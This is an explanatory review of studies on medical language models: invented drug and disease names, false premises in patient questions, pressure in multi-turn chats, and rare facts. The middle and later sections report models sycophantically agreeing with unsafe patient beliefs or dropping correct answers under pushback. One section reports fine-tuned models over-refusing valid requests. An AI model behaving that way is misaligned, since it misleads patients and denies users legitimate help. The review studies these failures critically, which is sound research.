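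Any reply could contain wrong numbers or outdated advice, so these errors allow a fairer comparison. They occurred in 5 of the 225 replies to questions with an invented element (2.2%) and 5 of the 275 others (1.8%). The contrast between the two groups nearly disappears for these errors, although ten cases are too few to prove much.

The 26.7% rate is also hard to interpret by itself because it averages over very different inventions. Under the rules, an invented protocol could lead to a consequential error, while an invented person or paper generally could not. The rate was 70% for questions about skull measurements and the mechanics of tooth movement, where most of the inventions were protocols, concepts or equations, and zero for questions about cases and landmark studies.

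A more useful figure comes from the questions whose inventions could count as protocols, because the models could make this mistake only on those. The models gave these questions 65 replies of at least 500 characters, and 57 of them (88%) contained no hedging. The 88% may be somewhat too high or too low, because a program looked for hedging with a list of 36 patterns. It would have counted a reply that flatly denied the protocol existed as an acceptance if the wording matched none of the patterns, and it could have missed a gullible reply that contained a stray qualifier.

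### Drug names with familiar endings

A model may treat an invented name as real because part of the name is real. The World Health Organization standardises many drug names so that drugs in the same class share an ending, such as *-cillin* for penicillin antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a word part is enough for a model to treat an invented drug as real.

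The researchers took 653 real drugs from an American Medical Association list, each with a different word part in its name that marks its class. They made two new names for each drug. For ampicillin, these were "dimicillin", which has an invented beginning and the real ending, and "dimiglimto", which is entirely invented. They searched Google for every name of the first kind to make sure that no such drug existed.

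Ten models then answered two kinds of question. The multiple-choice question asked what dimicillin is, and its options were the definition of the class, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The open question asked whether dimicillin is effective and appropriate for a condition that the real drug treats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each open reply treated the drug as real, and agreed with human judges on 92% of a sample of 300.

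In both tasks, the models accepted names with a real drug ending, like dimicillin, more readily than names without one, like dimiglimto. Larger models were more likely than small ones to choose the class definition for an invented drug in the multiple-choice task, presumably because they know the endings better. The models date from 2024 to early 2026. The detailed results cover three small ones with about 7 billion parameters, and this table gives their results on the open questions. The figures for real drugs are averages calculated from the paper's results for separate groups of drugs.

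| Model | Invented drugs treated as real | Real drugs treated as real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 39.0% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.1% | 74% |
| Meditron3 7B | 71.2% | 86% |

Meditron3, a version of Qwen2.5 with further medical training, accepted more real drugs as real than Qwen2.5 did, but also almost twice as many invented ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for real and invented drugs shrank from 38 percentage points to 15. The medical training seems to have made the model more likely to accept any drug name, and worse at telling which drugs exist.

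No model could get every name right from memory. Of the 653 real drugs, 37 never appear in OLMo's training text, so it has no more information about them than about dimicillin.

A reader could not easily spot the mistakes from the replies. When Gemini 3 Flash, a model from late 2025, treated an invented drug as real, it expressed uncertainty in only 1.8% of its replies, compared with 5.0% when it treated a real drug as real. Mo and colleagues also checked the claims in 70 replies, from various models, that treated an invented drug as real. In 55, at least some of the information was true of a real drug, often because the model had treated the invented name as another name for that drug. A doctor who looked up one of those claims might find it confirmed, but for a different drug.

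### What the model gets from the ending

Models' explanations seldom reveal that they are guessing from a name. When Mo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 to explain its choices for 70 invented drugs, it chose the class definition for 41 of them, but only 8 of its explanations mentioned the word part. The researchers therefore measured the effect of the ending directly, by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the correct definition when one or both parts of a real drug's name change. The probabilities in this example are invented.

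| Name | Beginning | Ending | Probability of the penicillin definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ampicillin | Real | Real | 0.90 |
| Dimicillin | Invented | Real | 0.70 |
| Ampiglimto | Real | Invented | 0.20 |
| Dimiglimto | Invented | Invented | 0.10 |

The real name raises the probability by 0.80 over the fully invented one, and the real ending alone raises it by 0.60. The affix score is the ratio of the two:

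$$\frac{0.70 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.75$$

In this example, three quarters of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin comes from the ending "-cillin". An eighth (0.10 out of 0.80) comes from the beginning alone, and the remaining eighth appears only with the whole name. Mo and colleagues averaged such scores over ten invented variants of each drug and classed a drug as dependent on its affix if the affix's score was the largest by at least 0.1.

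On the multiple-choice questions, this was true of 120 of the 653 real drugs for OLMo, 206 for Qwen2.5 and 204 for Meditron3. OLMo also tended to rely more on the word part for drugs that were rarer in its training text. A correct answer about an uncommon drug may therefore be a guess from its name, and such guesses can fail when a drug is an exception to the class its name suggests.

Antazoline, an antihistamine in some allergy eye drops, is one such exception. When asked whether it works for allergic conjunctivitis, OLMo described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, as the similarly named naphazoline does, and replied that it was not a standard treatment. The same shortcut that makes a model accept dimicillin can make it reject a true claim about a real drug. Similarly, in the sentence experiments, a word that suited the topic could outweigh the sentence's lack of meaning.

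Asking the models to reason before they answered made them less likely to accept invented drugs but slightly more likely to reject real ones, the same trade-off as in the screening example. Mo and colleagues also found a single direction in OLMo's activations that controls how strongly a familiar word part leads the model to classify a name as a drug. Moving the activations one way along this direction made the model switch its answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the invented names it had strongly classified as drugs. Moving them the other way made it accept 76% of the invented names it had strongly rejected. They tested this only on invented names, so we don't know how many real drugs the first change would have made the model reject.

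Models sometimes accept fake drug names that lack a familiar ending. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spot fabricated medications, and Mo and colleagues cite it as evidence that models have mistaken Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs.

### Could such cases occur in practice?

Doctors do not normally make up a disease and ask for advice about it. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that tested medical models with misleading, hostile or altered input. They assessed whether a practising clinician could plausibly have asked the questions, and judged 11 studies plausible, 19 implausible and three mixed. They judged the 300 cases from Omar and colleagues implausible because of "intentional misrepresentation", the same reason they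 gave for 14 of the other 18 implausible studies.

Their rules make an exception for false information that could have come from a patient's faulty memory, a handover mistake or incomplete notes, provided that the prompt is a request for clarification. The judgement therefore depends partly on why somebody wrote the false detail. That reason is irrelevant to testing whether a model notices the detail, because the model has only the text, and "serum neurostatin: raised" is the same whether a researcher invented it or a clerk typed it by mistake.

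But the criticism is right that the failure rates alone don't show how often patients would be affected. Omar and colleagues put an invented detail in every case, so their 66% is the failure rate when such a detail is present. An estimate for patients would also require knowing how many real charts and questions contain something that doesn't exist. Medical Economics names three ways this could happen by accident (a typing error, an old mistake copied into a new note and a misheard symptom) but gives no figures for any of them.

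Dictation software can also add terms that nobody said. In one transcript, Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, produced "hyperactivated antibiotics", which do not exist. Fake papers can introduce invented terms too. The inventor of bixonimania, a made-up disease, used them deliberately, and she describes her project in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

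Typing errors usually produce a distorted version of a real name, unlike an invented term such as "cardiac spiral sign", which resembles nothing in particular. If a note lists "hydralyzine", for example, the writer may have meant hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, or hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. A model should name both drugs and ask which one was meant. Replying only that no such drug exists would be unhelpful, and picking one without mentioning the other would be dangerous. Mo and colleagues' invented names are closer to typing errors than Omar and colleagues' are, because they contain a real part, but Mo and colleagues chose them so that no particular drug was the intended one.

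When a realistic error could stand for something real, the right response depends on what the writer meant, and researchers lose much of the certainty that made invented entities attractive. They could recover it by taking errors from real notes where the correct word is known, such as drug names that a pharmacist later corrected.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that models can repeat other false claims when these appear in realistic hospital notes, so more realistic material would not necessarily produce better scores either. Omar's team planned to apply its method to real patient records with the identifying details removed, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Such records would also contain rare tests, new drugs and odd-sounding signs that do exist, so the team could count how many of those a model rejects along with the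 fakes.

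## Patient questions and requests built on false premises

A question can mention only real diseases and drugs and still rest on a false premise. For example, a man might ask what to expect now that his mother's lymphoma is too advanced to treat. He assumes that advanced lymphoma can't be treated, but doctors can usually treat it and sometimes cure it. A model that replies with sound advice about end-of-life care answers his question but doesn't correct a belief that could lead to his mother's death.

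Most of the false premises researchers have tested are ordinary false generalisations like this one. The main exception is in a study of drugs with two names, which comes closer to testing impossible claims than the exam questions or invented diseases do.

### Why a drug cannot be safer than itself

Acetaminophen is the drug in Tylenol, so anyone who asks a model why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol is asking why a drug is safer than itself. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested requests of this kind with 50 drugs, each with one generic name and one brand name. For each drug, they asked models to write a persuasive letter warning people that the version under one name had new side effects and telling them to take the version under the other instead.

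The five models date from 2023 and 2024. The team had earlier found that all five could match the drugs' brand and generic names almost perfectly. Even so, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B complied with 47, and Llama 3 70B rejected the most, at 21.

The researchers then added two kinds of hint to the prompt. One told the model it could refuse if it saw a logical flaw, and the other asked it to first recall how the brand and generic names were related. With only the permission to refuse, GPT-4 rejected 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o rejected 31. With both hints, each rejected 47 (94%) and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. For the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, the hints mostly increased refusals without the explanation, from 1 to 33. Such refusals would not help a patient who still thinks the drugs are different.

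Hints like these work only if somebody knows in advance which fact matters, so Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B. Each of the 300 training examples paired one of the misleading requests with a good refusal from a larger model. They then tested both models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples.

| Model | Rejected before training | Rejected after training | Rejected with the correct reason after training |
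| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 100 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30 | 99 | 70 |

The gains carried over to requests about singers, writers and places with two names. But all 300 training examples ended in a refusal, so a model could have reached 100% by learning to refuse any similar request. The last column is better evidence that the models had learned to use their knowledge, because a model that refused out of habit would not give the right reason.

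To check for such a habit, the researchers wrote 20 requests that a model ought to fulfil, ten of them based on real drug safety recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B fulfilled 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause over-rejection, because the models still complied in most cases and explained their refusals by saying the request might be unrealistic. That conclusion is too generous, because refusing a quarter or two fifths of valid requests is a substantial failing, and a model that mistook an improbable claim for an impossible one would give the same explanation. With only 20 requests, though, the true refusal rates are very uncertain.

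### Is the premise strictly impossible?

If "Tylenol" and "acetaminophen" both mean the chemical, the claim that one is safer than the other contradicts itself. But people also use the names for products, which can differ. Two tablets with the same active ingredient may contain different dyes or fillers, and a patient who is allergic to a dye in one will do better with the other. In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules, and for a while a letter telling people to take another maker's acetaminophen would have been good advice.

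The letters in the experiment gave newly found side effects as the reason. A side effect of the active ingredient would occur with both versions of the drug, so on the most natural reading the premise is impossible. The premise could also mean that the side effects come from one maker's product, which is improbable but true when that product is contaminated. A good reply would explain that the drug is the same and ask whether the warning concerned a particular product or batch. The FDA recalls among the valid requests matter because a model that has learned only that "these are the same drug" could reject a real warning.

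### Myths about cancer

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began by asking three cancer doctors to rate answers to 25 real questions sent to a cancer charity. On average, the doctors rated the answers from each of the three models tested higher than those from the charity's social workers, but they noticed that the models often didn't correct patients' misconceptions.

To study this on a larger scale, the researchers collected 994 myths about cancer treatment, such as the belief that everyone with colorectal cancer needs a colostomy bag for life. They turned the myths into test questions in four steps:

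1. A language model wrote questions from invented patients who took the myth for granted.
2. A model answered each question.
3. GPT-4o checked whether the answer had corrected the myth, and the researchers kept the questions on which it had failed completely.
4. Cancer doctors reviewed 888 of these questions. They confirmed that 585 contained a false premise and came with a sound correction.

The doctors found no false premise in another 150 questions, which became a separate test of whether models correct patients who are right. The researchers discarded the remaining 153.

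| Type of myth | Share of questions | Example of what the patient assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only one treatment | 22% | This bladder cancer requires immediate surgery |
| No treatment | 21% | Doctors cannot treat advanced lymphoma |
| Inevitable side effect | 18% | Colorectal cancer means a permanent colostomy |
| Wrong cause | 12% | Chemotherapy five years ago is causing this knee pain |
| Underestimated risk | 12% | Skin checks will catch any new melanoma |
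| No symptoms, no disease | 8% | A woman who feels well can skip cervical screening |
| Other | 7% | A hepatitis B vaccine will help someone recover from liver cancer |

None of these assumptions is impossible, and the one about knee pain may not be false. Some hormone treatments for breast cancer cause joint pain for years, so the patient's treatment may be causing her pain, even if she blames the wrong part of it. A model should mention other possible causes without telling her that she is mistaken.

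GPT-4o scored the answers of 17 models. An answer got 1 point if it fully corrected the premise, 0 if it showed some awareness of the problem, and −1 if it showed none. Three models from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, fully corrected 42.1%, 41.4% and 40.0% of the premises, respectively. In the first version of the paper, which predated GPT-5, no model exceeded 30%. Every model did badly on the myths about missing treatments and inevitable side effects. GPT-5's lead came mostly from questions about wrong causes, underestimated risks and diseases without symptoms.

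These percentages are a poor guide to how often patients get uncorrected answers, because the researchers kept questions that a model had failed. This selection also makes some comparisons between models unfair. About half of the candidate questions were in the set because GPT-4o had failed them, so its score of 5.8% is less surprising than Zhu and colleagues suggest.

### The price of a suspicious prompt

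The 150 questions without a false premise provide a comparison that many similar tests lack. The researchers used an automatic method to find a prompt that would make models more likely to detect false premises. They also tried adding a "monitor" to a system in which several copies of GPT-4o discuss each case.

| System | False premises corrected | Sound questions left alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
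| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the cautious prompt | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4o group | 2% | 90% |
| GPT-4o group with a monitor | 81% | 35% |

The cautious prompt also lowered Gemini's score on MedQA from 92% to 85%. Whether it is worth using depends on how many questions contain a false premise. Let *q* be that share. Gemini normally mishandles 59% of the questions with a false premise and 4% of the others, and with the cautious prompt it mishandles 12% and 32%. The two error rates are equal when

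$$0.59q + 0.04(1-q) = 0.12q + 0.32(1-q)$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.37. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the prompt helps only when more than about 37% of questions have a false premise. If 5% of them do, the prompt raises the overall error rate from about 7% to 31%.

The actual harm is probably smaller. Models had flagged all 150 sound questions as containing a false premise, so these questions were unusually easy to misjudge, and an unnecessary correction may do less harm than a missed one. But an unnecessary correction can also be the most serious error, as when a model corrects a patient whose strange story is true.

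### What doctors do with real questions

In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied real patient questions, starting with 33,090 exchanges between patients and verified clinicians on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, all from before ChatGPT existed. GPT-5 summarised the patient's question and the question the doctor seemed to be answering. If the two differed substantially, it listed the misconceptions the doctor had corrected. This left 1,103 exchanges in which the doctor had redirected the patient.

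That is about 3% of the exchanges, far below the 37% at which the cautious prompt would become worth using. The true share may be higher, because a doctor who checked 60 of the unflagged exchanges found one that GPT-5 had missed. If one in 60 is typical, GPT-5 missed about 500, and the share is nearer 5%. Other sources of questions may contain more false premises. *What Patients Really Ask* (Xiong, Jia and Wong, 2026) reports that a considerable portion of its everyday questions contained incorrect assumptions, and that such questions were more likely to follow earlier ones that also contained errors.

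In one of the paper's examples, modelled on the real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to remove a splinter from it. Foot infections can spread quickly in people with diabetes, so a response should redirect her to a doctor that day, because instructions for removing the splinter could delay her. GPT-5 warned her about infection and then explained how to proceed.

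The researchers therefore scored replies to a sample of 100 questions on whether the model addressed any of the false assumptions and whether it still gave the advice that depended on them. Doctors wrote a separate criterion for each question. For this question, the criterion was whether the reply described how to remove a splinter.

| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Still gave the advice |
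| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% |

For GPT-5 the two figures add up to 161%, so at least 61 of its 100 replies must have done both. The correction was sometimes easy to miss. Doctors looked at ten GPT-5 replies that addressed a false assumption, and in three of them the correction made up no more than 5% of the text.

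GPT-5 did much better here than on the cancer myths, where it corrected 42%, but the tests differ. Zhu and colleagues selected cancer questions that models had failed and required a full correction, while Sambara and colleagues did not select questions this way and gave credit for addressing any one of several assumptions.

The second column may overstate the danger. A reply that sends the woman to an emergency department and then mentions tweezers counts the same as one that only mentions tweezers. The standard is also based on a single doctor's Reddit reply, and another doctor might have answered the question as asked. In another of the paper's examples, a patient's smart ring shows a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute, and the doctor replies that this can't be accurate because the patient would be unresponsive. A faulty reading is by far the most likely explanation, but some heart-rhythm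 disorders slow the pulse almost that much. The doctor treated an improbable claim as an impossible one, and a model that suggested checking the pulse by hand would have given better advice.

### What happens when the patient asks again

These tests stop after one reply, but a real patient can ask a follow-up question or argue. Performance falls as the conversation continues, even when nobody pressures the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used 2,437 threads from the same Reddit forum. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku corrected about 85% of the misconceptions in patients' first questions, but the rate fell to about 50% within two follow-ups.

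Part of the reason is that models build on their own mistakes. According to an earlier paper on these threads, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 gave a wrong reply 6.3% of the time after a correct one and 38.6% of the time after a wrong one. This difference could also arise because some threads are harder than others, but much of the decline disappeared when Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier replies with the doctors' replies, which suggests that the earlier mistakes were a cause.

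Two studies from August 2026 put models under deliberate pressure. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a patient defends an unsafe belief over five messages. The beliefs all contradict clear public health advice, and a doctor reviewed the safe answer to every case. Joy and Farhan gave the conversations to 20 models under four different prompts, and another model, Qwen3 32B, judged the replies.

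| Patient's message | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
| --- | --- |
| Asks about the belief | 5.9% |
| Says it has worked for them before | 58.5% |
| Says friends and family agree | 39.0% |
| Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

At the dip in the middle, 46.3% of the replies were too vague to count as either safe or unsafe, so the dip is not a recovery. In one conversation about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen under different names, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice three times and then agreed with the patient. Failing to act on the fact that both contain the same drug can lead to an overdose, which could destroy the patient's liver.

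GPT-5.4-Mini, the most resistant model, agreed with the patient at least once in 50.3% of conversations, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 94.7%. Both are from 2026, but neither is among the strongest models of that year. The patient's messages were also fixed in advance, so the patient never responded to a good explanation, as a real one might. When Joy and Farhan shuffled the four challenges for six of the models, five still agreed at least once in more than 80% of conversations, so the order of the messages was not the main reason they agreed.

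The other study found far lower rates. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 500 medical questions from US government health websites. They paired each question with a plausible false claim that a doctor had checked. When the user made the false claim in the first message, the models endorsed it 2.53% of the time. In other trials, the user made the claim after the model had answered the question, and the models abandoned correct first answers 6.99% of the time.

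The choice of models can't fully explain the gap, because both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5 72B. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the patient in 34.9% of its MedPRESS replies but gave in to only 0.41% of the challenges from Ping and colleagues. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 65.4% and 9.45%. The number of challenges can't fully explain the gap either, because most MedPRESS replies were already unsafe after the first challenge.

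What counts as giving in probably explains more of it. In MedPRESS, a reply that contains a warning but also helps the patient carry out the unsafe plan counts as agreement. Ping and colleagues asked whether the model had given up a correct fact. A model could go on saying that too much acetaminophen damages the liver while helping a patient to space out the doses of two products, and it would pass the second test but fail the first. (GPT-OSS-120B's 0.41% also deserves some caution, because the same model served as the judge, although its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters.)

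### Not knowing, not checking and complying

A model can fail on a false premise for three reasons. It may lack the relevant fact, it may have the fact but never compare the premise with it, or it may detect that the premise is false and give the user what they asked for anyway. Each cause needs a different remedy. More medical training or a search tool could help a model that lacks the fact, and an instruction to check premises could help one that doesn't make the comparison, but neither will do much for a model that detects the false premise and still complies.

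A test that scores only one answer to each question can't separate these causes. If a model tells the man with the sick mother about hospice care, it may lack the fact about lymphoma, have failed to use it, or have avoided contradicting him. Researchers need at least one more measurement to find out which.

The simplest way to check whether a model failed out of ignorance is to test the fact separately. Chen and colleagues did this with drug names, and their results rule out ignorance as the main cause of the letters. The two studies of pressure make this check within the conversation, since a model that gives the right answer and later abandons it was able to produce it. In MedPRESS, models gave safe advice in reply to 84.3% of the opening messages, so most of the later failures were not due to ignorance.

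Separating a failure to check from compliance is harder. When Chen and colleagues gave the model permission to refuse, they also invited it to look for a logical flaw, so either could have caused the improvement. Sambara and colleagues have the best design for this because they repeated their test with three kinds of help: telling the model to identify any false assumptions before it answered, giving it a list of the assumptions that the doctor had corrected, or adding passages retrieved from medical texts. The retrieved passages made every model less likely to give the advice that depended on the false assumptions, but also less likely to address those assumptions. The table shows how often each model still gave the advice without help, when told to look for false assumptions, and when given the list.

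| Model | No help | Told to look for false assumptions | Given the false assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 55% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 52% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 74% | 67% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 56% | 49% |

The drop from the first column to the second roughly measures failure to check, and the drop from the second to the third measures failure to find the error after checking. The remaining failures are compliance. Llama's 74 failures consist of 22 from not checking, 13 from not finding the error and 39 from complying. For GPT-5's 73 failures, the corresponding figures are 1, 12 and 60. Differences of a few points mean little with only 100 questions, and some of the failures attributed to compliance must come from the strict scoring of replies that included a warning. Still, compliance is the largest category for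 every model, and it accounts for most of the failures of GPT-5, which recognised false assumptions most often.

The cancer questions provide weaker evidence of the same kind. The cautious prompt more than doubled how often Gemini corrected false premises. It could not have listed the facts behind hundreds of different myths, so Gemini presumably knew many of them already. But the prompt also made Gemini find false premises in 32% of sound questions, so some of the new corrections may have come from general suspicion rather than knowledge.

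### How far sycophancy explains the failures

This kind of compliance is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user against what the model itself can recall or work out. Training is a plausible cause, because the people who score replies may prefer replies that do what they asked over corrections. None of these studies tested this by changing how a model was rewarded, but Chen and colleagues showed that further training, using 300 refusals, can change the behaviour.

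Some deference to doctors is reasonable, because an answer is more likely to be wrong if a doctor disputes it than if a stranger does. Ping and colleagues found that models gave in to 9.01% of challenges from users who said they were physicians and 5.05% from laypeople. But the models also gave in to medical students (8.15%) more often than to nurses (5.77%), which is hard to defend as a judgement about expertise. Even when their instructions included the verified answer, they gave in to 6.30% of challenges.

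Invented sources had opposite effects depending on when the false claim came, a pattern that a simple tendency to agree with the user would not produce. They raised the rate at which models accepted the claim from 1.99% to 3.08% when it came in the first message, but lowered that rate from 8.69% to 5.67% when the claim came as a challenge to a correct answer.

The reasoning that two of the models wrote before replying offers a possible explanation. When users cited fake sources, the models spent more of this reasoning on the user's claim and evidence if they had already answered the question (24.1% of sentences, compared with 18.2%). A citation seems to have given them something specific to check, and many citations failed the check. When more than 40% of the sentences were about the model's own earlier answer, the model gave in about 77% of the time. Ping and colleagues warn that this doesn't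 establish a cause, because a model that is already about to give in may question its earlier answer more.

Joy and Farhan tried to reduce unsafe agreement by telling the model to ignore any further comments, opinions or corrections from the user about the medical question. The instruction reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% of replies to 43.9%, but it would be dangerous in a clinic because patients' corrections are often right. For example, the man with the meat allergy might reply that his reactions come hours after he eats beef. That delay makes a tick bite a likely cause, but a model following the instruction would ignore it.

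In both studies of pressure, the user who pushes back is always wrong, so a model that never changed a correct first answer would look ideal. To test whether a model evaluates objections or just resists them, researchers could pair each conversation with one in which the patient is equally insistent but right. For example, a man might keep insisting that the lump in his breast could be cancer.

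## Rare but true claims that models dismiss or miss

False rejection is harder to study than false acceptance. Researchers can easily make up a disease to test whether a model accepts it, but to test whether a model dismisses a real one, they have to find patients who turned out to have it. False rejection is also harder to notice, because a model that overlooks a rare disease gives a sensible-looking answer about a common one.

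### Rare things with too much text, or too little

Journals favour strange cases, so some rare diseases make up a much larger share of medical writing than of actual cases. Medical textbooks cover phaeochromocytoma, an adrenal tumour that causes attacks of sweating, headache and high blood pressure, but many family doctors never diagnose one. A model trained on this text might suggest the tumour too often. Less striking rare conditions get less coverage, and a harm that a common drug causes in a small group of patients may get only one line in a long list of warnings. A model may have seen so little text about such a harm that it dismisses a true report as unfounded.

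Doctors should not give ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, to people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, because it can make the weakness worse. Suppose a woman with this disease says that taking ciprofloxacin for a bladder infection left her too weak to climb the stairs. She is describing a known danger, but a model trained only on what the drug treats might classify it as a coincidence.

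Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, measured how often ordinary medical text mentions the conditions a drug treats (indications) and those in which doctors must not give it (contraindications). They took 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a medical database, and randomly picked three indications and three contraindications for each. They then searched for the names of those conditions in the drug's Wikipedia article and in 40 abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research. They also searched the official FDA labels, which they found for 472 of the drugs.

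| Text | Indications named | Contraindications named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% |
| FDA label (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% |

In Wikipedia and PubMed together, the odds that the text names an indication are about twice the odds that it names a contraindication:

$$\frac{0.290/0.710}{0.159/0.841} \approx 2.2$$

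Famous drugs have longer articles, which could distort this ratio, so the researchers also compared each drug only with itself and got almost the same ratio (2.19). Half of the PubMed abstracts came from a search for harms, but this barely helped because papers about a drug's toxicity seldom list the existing conditions that make the drug unsafe.

Both kinds of fact appeared in FDA labels about equally often, so the missing contraindications are not too obscure to have been written down. But only 2.6% of the contraindications appeared in the label's "Contraindications" section. Most of those found elsewhere in the labels were in the warnings or in the advice on particular groups of patients. Four people read a sample of the matching sentences and classed more than 80% of those about contraindications as warnings or precautions, and only about 10% as outright bans. Many of the study's contraindications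 are therefore risks that a doctor might sometimes accept, so a model that answered "use with care" would not always be wrong.

### The same gap in small models

Rayeed and colleagues then tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024, on these facts. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as one saying that a drug treats "the disease called", and five possible endings. They took the ending with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

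Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 49.8% in the largest (14 billion). Accuracy on contraindications, which specify who should not take a drug, rose only from 22.2% to 27.2%, so even the largest model was still close to chance.

Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models fail because the text lacks safety facts, rather than because they reason badly about risk. Part of their evidence is that when the researchers added a passage naming the right condition, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications.

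Missing text can't be the whole explanation, though. Even on facts that Wikipedia names, the largest model scored 84.2% for indications and only 40.0% for contraindications, although the second figure is rough because Wikipedia named just 40 of the 600 contraindications in this test. The researchers suggest that articles describe a drug's uses at the top and put its dangers in long lists. The contraindication questions may also be harder. You can often tell what a drug treats from its class, or even from the ending of its name, but you can't tell from the name "ciprofloxacin" that a muscle disease is a contraindication. The researchers call the link between text and accuracy a correlation, since they could not check what Qwen2.5's developers had trained it on.

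They also gave models part of the FDA label, which helped only when it contained the answer. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8% on the 135 questions about contraindications for which the label named the right condition, but fell from 17.1% to 12.2% on the other 211. Over all 346 questions, it rose from about 26% to 29%.

All the tested models are small, and the strongest models of late 2026 very probably know about ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis. But overall accuracy on medical exams does not show whether they know the thousands of less famous facts of this kind.

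### Failing to list a disease and ruling it out

Each rare disease affects few people, but together they affect about 300 million, or roughly one person in 27. A model that always assumed a patient didn't have a rare disease would be right for most patients but would fail a very large number of people.

A model can miss a rare but true diagnosis or wrongly dismiss it. Take a woman with acute intermittent porphyria, an inherited disease that causes attacks of severe abdominal pain. If a model suggests only gallstones, an ulcer and appendicitis, it has missed her disease but hasn't claimed that she doesn't have it, since any short list of diagnoses leaves out thousands of diseases. Someone else may still think of porphyria after the scans come back clear. But if the model tells her that porphyria is far too rare to consider, she may never ask for the urine test that would show it.

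Nearly all the research measures whether models list the right disease among possible diagnoses. *RareBench* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, compared specialist physicians with GPT-4, which is now outdated, and found that the model's diagnoses improved when the prompt included examples of similar patients. In DeepRare, a system that Zhao, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model searches the medical literature and uses specialised diagnostic tools. Given patients' symptoms in a standard vocabulary, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57.2% of cases, compared with 33.4% for the next best method, a reasoning model working alone. Much of the ability to find a rare disease therefore seems to come from looking things up, which fits the finding that models use rare facts well once they have them.

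However, every patient in such a benchmark has a rare disease, so a system would lose no points for never suggesting a common one. In a general clinic, the same system might send hundreds of people with ordinary stomach aches for genetic tests. DeepRare's score of 57.2% measures only how well it chooses among rare diseases, because the benchmark doesn't test whether it can tell which patients have one.

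Models do badly at listing possible diagnoses even when the focus is not on rare disease. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which a team from Mass General Brigham gave 21 models realistic cases and asked them to "play doctor". According to Stuff, when the models had only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms, they failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time. The missing conditions may have been common ones, and a single omission was presumably enough for a list to fail. These failures are worrying for anyone with an unusual disease, because doctors seldom test for a condition that isn't on the list. However, the models left the missing conditions out without denying that the patients could have them.

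### Probabilities before and after a test

A model that gives probabilities could avoid ruling anything out, because later test results can raise even a one-in-a-million probability. But the probabilities have to be roughly right, and human clinicians are bad at estimating them. In 2021, Morgan and colleagues published estimates from 553 US practitioners for a set of short cases. The typical estimate of a woman's probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram in routine screening was 50%, but the true figure is between 3% and 9%. Practitioners also put the chance of a urinary infection at 20% in a patient without symptoms, when it is at most about 1%.

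In 2023, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues asked GPT-4 for estimates on the same cases, 100 times each. Its average error was smaller than the clinicians' in all five cases, both before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, it had no consistent advantage. For the patient without urinary symptoms, GPT-4's median estimate was 26%, even further from the truth than the clinicians' median. Its average error was still smaller because its individual answers varied less.

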